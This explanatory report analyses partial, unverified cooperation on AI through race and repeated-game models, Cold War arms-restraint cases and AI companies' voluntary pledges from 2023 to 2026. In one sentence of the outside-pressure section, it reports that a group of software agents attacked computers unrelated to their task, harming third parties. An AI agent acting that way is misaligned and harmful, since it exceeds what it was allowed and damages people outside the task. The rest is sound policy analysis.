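# Partial cooperation on AI among companies and governments: promises that are hard to check and leverage over outsiders

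## What partial cooperation is, and when an unverified promise can hold

Partial cooperation on AI is an arrangement that covers only some of the relevant companies and governments, or only some of what they do, usually without binding law. Examples would include several companies promising to test their models before release, or two governments agreeing on one military use of AI while competing over everything else. The companies and states that join are participants. An outsider, or third party, is a company or state that has not joined but whose conduct affects whether the arrangement works.

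A full treaty would cover every actor that matters, bind them in law, and include penalties and verification. Verification is any process that gives one party evidence of whether another is keeping its promise. The Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, comes close. For AI, such treaties exist only as proposals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses one of these proposals as a test case. In this plan, by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models), inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

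Without an agreement, each developer sets its pace by guessing what its rivals will do. This need not lead to a flat-out race, because a company can take a unilateral step, slowing down alone in the hope that others will follow. It can also make a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if named others do the same. Partial cooperation often starts with one of these.

Governments and companies settle for partial arrangements largely because AI is hard to inspect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that inspectors can observe nuclear infrastructure, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspecting AI would therefore require access to military and economic secrets. Instead of a universal treaty, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states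 and companies that would enforce a few standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, to make military systems recognisable. For the same reason, most promises of AI restraint are hard-to-verify commitments, meaning that if one participant broke its word, the others would probably not see it, or would see it too late. Defection means breaking a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain, openly or in secret.

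The restraint at issue is that of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The US and Chinese governments can regulate their own developers and bargain with each other. Developers in turn depend on a few chip suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds machines that TSMC needs to do so. A government that can tell these suppliers where to sell has leverage, which is the ability to change an outsider's conduct by withholding something it needs, offering something it wants or threatening a penalty. The best-known form of leverage is export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or technology (here mainly AI chips and chipmaking machines) to named destinations. Export controls do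 not stop a developer that is behind from copying by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities.

Most other states have no frontier developer, and they can be harmed by agreements they had no part in. In an essay published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked American companies to slow down together and called for tighter chip controls on China. Aditya Sinha, who ranks India third, replied in The New Indian Express that for a country in that position, every measure for slowing China slows everyone else too.

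### A race that the two sides enter once

The usual argument against restraint is that the United States should keep building AI whether or not China does, because if China stopped, the United States could take the lead. China reasons the same way, so both race, though both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone is worthless in this situation, because each side does better by breaking it, whatever the other side does.

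Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when that reasoning fails. Their preprint comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the authors are not neutral about the answer, but the algebra is easy to check. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. The prize is artificial superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every economically relevant domain. Racing brings speed, but if the racing state wins there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control. A state that pauses and still wins runs no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and four parameters settle the rest:

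- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research progress and wealth. It is zero at parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whoever built the system, and it can exceed the value of winning.
- Uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

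If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). At σ = 0.1 that factor is about 4.5, enough to turn an even contest into an 82% chance. Write q for the chance that the *other* side wins when both make the same choice. Comparing expected payoffs, a state does best to pause opposite a pausing rival if

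C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

and to pause even opposite a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × q − 1.

For two equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9, in units of a safe win. If the harm from losing control is below 1.6, both race, and neither can do better by changing course alone. The preprint calls this case Preemption. Above 8.9, which it calls Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the thresholds, in the case it calls Trust, each state would pause if it were sure the other would pause and would race if it were not, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.

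The remaining world, Subversion, requires one side to be ahead. Suppose the frontrunner's lead is 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. For costs between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and fears the catastrophe more than it fears the laggard. The laggard races because the frontrunner's pause is its one opening.

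The value of a promise depends on which world the two sides are in. In Preemption both would break it, in Safe Harmony neither needs it, and in Subversion the frontrunner would keep it but the laggard would not. A believable promise can change the outcome in Trust, where only each side's belief about the other separates the good outcome from the bad one. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the real race has the structure of Trust, and suggest that a credible conditional commitment by one state would lead the other to cooperate as well.

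Cutting the winner's advantage to 0.7, or doubling σ to 0.2, halves how much equal rivals must fear catastrophe before they leave Preemption, from about 1.6 to about 0.8. Talk of a winner-take-all AI race therefore makes agreement harder, if leaders believe it. Sinha reads Amodei's essay as a plan for Subversion, and objects that in the Leuven model Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it runs short of chips. The preprint has no variable for chip supply, but its formulas support the objection. Widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the laggard's threshold for pausing from 3.6 to 4.1, and cuts its chance of overtaking a paused frontrunner from about 38% to 8%. On these numbers, denying chips to a rival protects a frontrunner that has slowed down, but gives the rival no reason to slow down itself.

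Several assumptions make pausing look better in the model than it might be. The model assumes that a state that pauses runs no risk of catastrophe. It also assumes that somebody always wins the race, even when both sides pause, so its "moratorium" is really careful development, and it doesn't fully account for doubt about whether the prize exists. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, in which median forecasts of outright extinction are often closer to 5%. The model also assumes that both states want the same thing, whereas *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds signs that the United States cares more about building frontier models and China more about spreading their use. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, concedes that current investment suggests the major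 powers still expect more gain than loss from racing.

A much simpler model gives the same central result, though. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets the value of nobody building at zero. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being attractive when the chance of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is 10% for k = 9 and 1% for k = 99. One commenter objected that a leader might personally see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make k much smaller.

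### The same choice, period after period

Developers and governments make these choices repeatedly. A company decides every few months how hard to push its next model, and it can partly see what its rivals did last time. This repetition makes promises stronger than they would be in a one-off race, because a party that cheats now may be worse off later.

Suppose each side gets R per period when both restrain themselves, T in a period when it cheats unseen, and P when both race, where T > R > P. Each side gives the next period a weight of d relative to this one, where d is between 0 and 1. If one side cheats, the other catches it in any given period with probability p, and both then race for good, a response economists call a grim trigger.

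Permanent restraint is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which sums to R/(1 − d). A permanent race is worth P/(1 − d). A side that cheats for one period gains T − R at once. With probability p it then exchanges restraint for racing from the next period onward, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

or, rearranged,

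p ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) × (1 − d)/d.

The condition is the same for a party that plans to cheat in every period, because each time it escapes detection it faces the same choice again. The first fraction compares the gain from cheating with what would be lost if cooperation broke down. The second measures the party's impatience.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, so that cheating unseen for one period gains 2. At d = 0.9, continued restraint is worth 30 and a permanent race is worth 10, so a cheat who is caught loses 0.9 × (30 − 10) = 18 in present value. A detection chance of 2/18, or about 11%, is therefore enough to deter cheating. At d = 0.6, the two values fall to 7.5 and 2.5, the loss from being caught falls to 3, and the detection chance must be about 67%. At d = 0.5, the loss is 2, so detection must be certain. Below that, even certain detection is not enough, because the gain from cheating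 exceeds the loss from being caught.

So a promise can hold even with fairly poor monitoring, provided both sides care about the future. Gan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In the example, a country that complies with a pause gets a payoff of 2.5. If it secretly advances instead, it gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time. The gamble stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. Monitoring at that level can deter cheating but can't reliably stop it, because a country that gambled anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

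The condition also shows when monitoring makes no difference. If T is no greater than R, as in the Trust world once each side is sure of the other, nobody gains by cheating and the required p is zero. If R is no greater than P, there is no gain from cooperation to protect. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a fuller model of two profit-maximising firms. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. The firms can practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. When the risk is low enough, there is no equilibrium in which the firms pace together indefinitely. When it is high enough, joint pacing can hold however long each firm hides its newest models. In the middle range, it holds only if the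 delay before a rival sees an internal model stays below a limit, because a firm can use the delay to build a lead that later punishment does not take away.

There is little evidence on how real players behave in such games, but price-fixing is analogous because colluding sellers also depend on patience and on seeing what the others do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents set prices against each other. Two patient agents settled on prices about 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one of the two was short-sighted, and to 7% when one had poorer data on its rival's past prices. With five patient agents, it was 3%. Price-setting programs are very different from governments, but all of these results except the last bear directly on d or p.

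### A near finish, and false alarms

The weight d depends on how much a participant cares about later payoffs and how likely it is that there will be a next period. If a participant's patience alone would give d = 0.95, a 5% chance per period that the race ends lowers d to about 0.90, and the required detection chance is again about 11%. A 37% chance lowers d to about 0.60 and raises the requirement to 67%. Once the chance of an ending passes roughly 47%, no monitoring is enough to sustain the promise. Unverified promises therefore become harder to sustain if participants expect recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors with less and less human work, even if it never happens.

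In Abraham and colleagues' model, the game ends whenever artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks, appears. When the chance of AGI is 5% per round, the ordinary returns from each round count 19 times as heavily against the final prize as they would on their own, compared with 1.5 times when the chance is 40%. It is even harder to sustain cooperation when everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in that round, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the one before it, and so on back to the first round.

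A close race also raises T, since a burst of cheating might win it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement's design mainly by how much defecting first would raise a party's probability of winning, with the smallest increase making the agreement most stable. That increase can grow during a pause that everyone respects. In Gan's model, chips keep accumulating while capabilities stand still, so a follower that breaks out at the start needs 12 months to catch the leader, but one that waits until month 24 needs less than six. This leaves the other side less time to respond, and at the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement is no longer worthwhile after about month 19.

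So far every alarm has been a true one. Suppose instead that in each period there is a chance f that the alarm goes off although both sides have complied, and that both then race for good. Working through the same comparison adds a term to the condition:

p ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) × (1 − d)/d + f × (T − P)/(R − P).

With the payoffs above, every percentage point of false alarms adds two points to the detection rate that restraint requires.

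| Weight on the next period (d) | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 5% false alarms per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 100% | impossible |

False alarms make honesty less valuable, since the honest side may be punished anyway. At d = 0.9 and a 5% false alarm rate, restraint is worth about 24 instead of 30. False alarms also end arrangements that nobody has broken, after 20 periods on average at that rate. Participants can soften the response by investigating first, or by racing for a while and then returning to restraint. But a softer response also punishes real cheats less, so detection has to improve to compensate.

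### What can hold up an unverified promise

Six supports can partly replace the inspectors and courts that enforce a treaty, by reducing the gain from cheating, making future consequences matter more, or making cheating more likely to be discovered.

The simplest reason an unverified promise can hold is self-interest. A participant that would restrain itself anyway, or would do so if others did, has little reason to cheat. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, adding that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers didn't commit either man to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

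Reputation can help an unverified promise hold. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops racing. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both possible, and if it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. At moderate trust, this can break an arrangement that would have held if the firms had found out more slowly.

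Reciprocity is the threat or promise to answer in kind. The grim trigger is its harshest form. *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of a repeated AI race, includes a milder form, in which a developer plays safe in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In this model, the other side may detect an unsafe developer at each step. All reciprocal strategies depend on seeing the other side's last move at least some of the time.

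One partial check is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Fudenberg and Koh argue in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that such an evaluator shortens or removes the lag between when a company builds a model and when its rivals learn of it, so pacing can hold under more conditions. How much this helps depends on how independent the evaluator is. Sinha's column contrasts bank examiners, who work for the supervisor, with an evaluator whom the company invites and contracts, and whose findings it can "narrowly" redact.

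Outside pressure comes from customers, courts, voters and governments. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join the cartel they describe partly to avoid being shut out of lucrative markets. Customers are a less reliable source of pressure. Sinha notes that when a group of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers unrelated to their task in the summer of 2026, the victims were third parties, and customers don't account for such harm when they choose a supplier.

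Offering benefits in return for restraint can make it worth more than defection to a state that would otherwise gain little from restraint. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up seeking nuclear weapons.

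## Arms restraint without inspection: nuclear tests, tactical weapons and biological weapons

Three times between 1958 and 1992, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to give up weapons or weapons tests without any system for inspecting each other. They stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years. They signed a treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union broke from the start. They also withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons based on pledges made in a few speeches. Enough time has passed that historians know fairly well who kept each promise and why.

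### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was unilaterally halting nuclear tests. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, this put political pressure on Washington. The Soviets gave up little by stopping first, because they had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one. President Dwight Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to send scientists to Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a test ban.

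In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville, a senior CIA scientist, reports the experts' conclusion that a worldwide network would have a good chance of detecting explosions above ground and under the oceans down to one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb. Such tests send out pressure waves and radio signals and leave radioactive debris. Underground tests produce only seismic waves, which look much like those of an earthquake. The network could tell the two apart in at least 90% of disturbances equivalent to five kilotons, but in only a small percentage at one kiloton. Perhaps 100 disturbances a year would still require on-site inspection. The American weapons scientists Brown and Bethe had already warned, in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, that burying a test, a technique meant to prevent fallout, might also be the best way to hide one.

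All this assumed 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. Nobody built this network, so each side had to rely on its own instruments during the moratorium.

The day after the experts finished, Eisenhower (1958) pledged in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that the United States would not test for one year from the start of treaty negotiations unless the Soviet Union did. He would extend the suspension year by year only if inspections were working and talks on other weapons were making progress. Negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and the United States and Britain stopped testing.

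The Soviet Union kept testing for a few more days and stopped after a test on 3 November. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being" anyway. If the United States had answered every breach in kind, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

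The three governments never set out the terms in a joint document, and their separate promises came to differ. In August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to test unless the Western powers resumed, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. The American promise ran only until 31 December 1959, and support for it was weakening. Time reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, wanted the United States to resume testing, perhaps underground. In December the physicist Harold Brown cabled from the technical talks that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should test again, according to a summary of the telegram in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Two days before the deadline, Eisenhower (1959) said in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free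 to resume, and promised only to announce any decision to do so first. Still, none of the three governments resumed testing for another 20 months.

France had promised nothing. It exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and tested three more by April 1961. The Soviet pledge was ambiguous about whether these tests released the Soviet Union from it, because France was a Western power and an American ally but had never tested before, so it had nothing to "resume". Moscow complained about the French tests and later cited them in its own defence, but it did not immediately respond with tests of its own, probably because France was about 15 years behind the United States and a first French bomb did little to change the balance between the superpowers.

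On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so two days later. The CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate from the following week, gives two main motives: the military's technical reasons for testing had grown, above all for missile defence, and Khrushchev wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame, but by July or August that no longer looked likely. They had been preparing test sites for many months.

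The estimate also shows that the American government did not know whether the Soviets had tested secretly during the moratorium. But better instruments would not have prevented the collapse, since the Soviet government announced over the radio that it would resume testing. The two sides had kept the moratorium going because neither wanted the blame for ending it, and because a test in the atmosphere was impossible to hide. It ended when Soviet leaders decided the tests were worth the blame. A pause can itself push a government towards that decision, because the list of things it wants to test keeps growing.

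Opinion in neutral countries turned out to be a weak sanction. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, proposed giving it a day or two to build. In his *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations* (1961), he suggested asking India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, whether India still held that whichever state resumed testing would bear the main responsibility for the consequences. The CIA estimate suggests that Moscow was counting on frightened neutral governments to press Washington for negotiations instead, because Washington was more sensitive to public opinion. According to the estimate, a conference of non-aligned states in Belgrade that week tended to support this expectation.

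On 5 September 1961, Kennedy ordered American testing to resume, but only in laboratories and underground (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The Soviets had prepared for new tests during the pause, so they got results sooner, and by then they had already exploded the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons.

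### Agreements fitted to what instruments could see

The next agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, required less. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. As Sinha points out in The New Indian Express, governments could detect atmospheric tests from a distance but not underground ones. The Geneva experts had found roughly the same difference in 1958.

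The signatories moved their tests underground, where the superpowers together exploded about one device a week for the next thirty years. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to limit weapons development. It also did not bind outsiders. France and China refused to sign and later tested in the atmosphere, and the United States and Britain extended their detection network to monitor them, according to the National Security Archive.

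The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) followed the same principle. In their first agreement, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers (silos and submarine tubes) for long-range missiles. Each side could use satellites to count silos and watch submarines under construction, but not to see how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone, which the agreement did not limit. Both sides went on to fit several warheads to each missile. So an agreement that covers only what instruments can detect may be easy to keep, but it gives each side a reason to expand whatever it leaves out.

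### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 and 1992

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range arms for use on the battlefield or at sea, such as artillery shells, mines and torpedoes. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and for some days US officials were unsure who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 27 September, President George H.W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical weapons and destroy many of them. He would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, but he invited Gorbachev to do the same. Gorbachev responded with his own pledges eight days later. In January 1992, Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, confirmed Gorbachev's pledges and added to them. The American, Soviet and Russian pledges are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

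| Tactical weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, short-range missiles and mines on land | Destroy all shells and missile warheads | Destroy all, including mines | End production |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy many, store the rest | Remove all to storage, destroy some | Destroy a third |
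| Air-defence missiles | No pledge | Store warheads, destroy some | Destroy half |
| Other weapons carried by aircraft | Keep | No unilateral cut | Destroy half |

Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, the deepest nuclear reductions up to that time. It cites estimates that the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 weapons in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and the Russian one from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* (2017) gives a wider range for the Soviet starting point, from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, a difference larger than the whole American tactical arsenal at the time.

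Even the American figures are not fully consistent. Corin notes that the United States had pledged to scrap its entire stock of 850 Lance missile warheads, yet by 1997 had dismantled 1,170 of them.

This worked without a treaty mostly because each side wanted to make the cuts anyway. A study by the US Joint Staff had already recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive and trouble-prone and which accurate conventional weapons had largely replaced. The Soviet military, like Washington, worried about losing control of Soviet warheads, and by early 1991 it had moved tactical weapons out of every non-Russian republic except Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. In repeated-game terms, neither side had much to gain by cheating, so each needed little evidence that the other was complying.

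It also helped that presidents could act alone. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, include the initiatives among measures that need no approval from Congress or parliament. Speed mattered because the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev spoke. The treaty on long-range weapons that he and Bush had signed in the summer of 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate. On 21 December 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to return all the tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by July 1992, and all three did.

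Sceptics argue that the cuts would have happened anyway. Corin quotes Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, who said in 1999 that Russia would have dismantled the weapons because they were obsolete. That is probably true of many of them, but it explains the timing less well. Without Bush's speech, Soviet leaders would have had less reason to commit publicly to cuts in the weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed.

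Later doubts about Russian compliance centre on the ground forces, where Moscow had promised to eliminate every nuclear warhead. In 2020 the American government concluded that Russia was not keeping all of its pledges. Its main evidence was the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Other evidence came from remarks by Russian officers. One told the press in 2003 that his missile and artillery troops still trained for nuclear strikes, and another told American officials in 2005 that he could not say whether Russia would carry out all of the initiatives. No American inspector had visited a Russian warhead depot to check. The speeches had also not defined their terms precisely, so even a full list of Russian warheads might not have settled every dispute.

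Russia replied in 2018 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and moved the rest to central storage. A Russian general said in 2007 that Russia had eliminated 50% of its air force's tactical weapons, 60% of those in missile defence and 30% of those on submarines, which closely matches Yeltsin's pledges. Outsiders have had no way to check these figures. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that a later American review found Russia in compliance after all. Official judgements can easily change like this when they depend on intelligence reports and officers' remarks.

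The most recent evidence looks worse for Russia. Kristensen and colleagues, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), estimate that Russia has 1,794 nonstrategic and defensive warheads, including about 130 for the ground forces' short-range missiles, but they call these numbers highly uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* notes that Vladimir Putin has also said Russia has placed tactical weapons in Belarus. In 2005 Moscow had assured other governments that all such weapons were on Russian soil. If these accounts are right, the initiatives have gradually weakened. Most of the reductions have nevertheless lasted for more than thirty years.

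### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet breach

Restraint on biological weapons also began with one side acting alone. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had already given up its programme, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then helped to write it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.

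The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says the Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme just as it was signing the convention, and calls that programme by far the largest and most sophisticated ever.

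A small directorate of the General Staff ran the military side. Biopreparat, an organisation of supposedly civilian institutes, did much of the research. This cover was plausible because the equipment and skills that produce vaccines can also produce weapons. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* makes the same point about any country with a large pharmaceutical industry.

In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and nobody could force it to open the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, became the first major defector in October 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, followed in 1992, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). One high-level defector in the 17 years after the signing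 is a detection rate of about 6% a year. In the previous section's example, even patient players needed a rate of 11%.

Detection might not have been enough, because the other members had no good way to respond. The United States had given up biological weapons because it saw little use for them, so threatening to build them again would not have been very credible. After Pasechnik defected, Washington and London raised the matter privately with Gorbachev. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, find that Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but that the two governments never got clear evidence that he had succeeded. Zilinskas adds that the defectors and other insiders described only the ostensibly civilian part. The larger part belonged to the Ministry of Defence and stayed secret.

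The United States kept its promise because it didn't want biological weapons, while the Soviet Union broke its own because its military wanted them and could hide them at little risk. Mistrust made the promise easier to break. Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the American announcement of 1969, and assumed that the work had continued in greater secrecy even though the United States had destroyed its stockpile.

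False accusations, which are easy to make, have also weakened the complaint procedure by making true ones easier to dismiss. In testimony to Congress in 2014, Leitenberg traced a Soviet campaign that began in 1949 and falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons. In 2022 Russia used both of the convention's routes for complaints against the United States, and the State Department said in *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) that it did so in bad faith.

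### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some weapons subject to arms control were hard to count. Outsiders could count missile silos by satellite, but their estimates of Soviet tactical warheads differed by almost 10,000, and a biological weapons laboratory could pass for a medical one. This weakens the first part of a common objection to learning from arms control, which is that weapons can be counted and lose their usefulness slowly, whereas software can be copied in minutes and improves within months.

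Large AI data centres are about as hard to hide as missile silos, but, as with vaccine plants, it is hard to tell from outside what they are being used for. Amodei has offered SALT as a model for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Governments could still limit chips, as SALT limited launchers, but developers would then have a strong reason to get more out of each chip, much as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile.

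The difference in speed is more serious. In September 1961 the CIA thought it very unlikely that any new Soviet design would become an operational weapon soon enough to matter in the next few months. Eisenhower could overlook a few extra tests, and Kennedy could answer a large series with a small one, because neither risked losing the arms race by waiting. An AI developer that gives a rival a few months' head start may fall a generation of models behind, so it needs to find out about cheating sooner. Outsiders matter more for the same reason. The moratorium survived France's tests in 1960, when France was 15 years behind, but a developer that stays out of an AI agreement might be only months behind.

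Copying also rules out relying on a promise to destroy an AI model. No outsider can be sure that every copy is gone, and the company can restore the model from a backup, whereas an army that scraps a nuclear shell has to manufacture a new one. AI promises therefore have to be about continuing conduct, such as what a company trains or releases, and someone has to keep checking them.

It may be easier to learn from insiders in AI, at least at companies. Pasechnik had to defect to tell the West what his institute was doing. Engineers at AI companies change employers and talk to journalists, so a company would have to keep many of them quiet to hide a large training run from the public. A secret government programme could restrict its staff much as the Soviet Union did, so this advantage is weakest for agreements between states.

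## Pledges that AI companies signed with governments, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their AI models for dangerous capabilities, guard them against theft and report publicly on their risks. Companies signed further pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House and in Paris in the autumn of 2026. None of the four pledges came with inspectors or penalties, so outsiders have had to judge compliance mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

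### The White House commitments of 2023

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. They all made the same eight commitments:

1. Test models by red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do, and have outsiders do the same.
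2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Report publicly on what models can do, where they fall short and how they performed in safety tests.
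7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public to understand it.

The companies intended to follow these commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* reported at the time that the commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models more powerful than existing ones. Read literally, the July text did not apply to a new model that was only the second best in the world. The September text compared each new model with the company's own best model instead.

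Only the sixth commitment required a company to report publicly. Outsiders could also check the fourth fairly easily, because a company has to publicize a reward to attract reports, and they could test some pictures for a marker. They could not see how a company guarded its model weights or what it told the government in private.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check all eight commitments. They divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analyses. A company got a point if its documents showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole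 team settled the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

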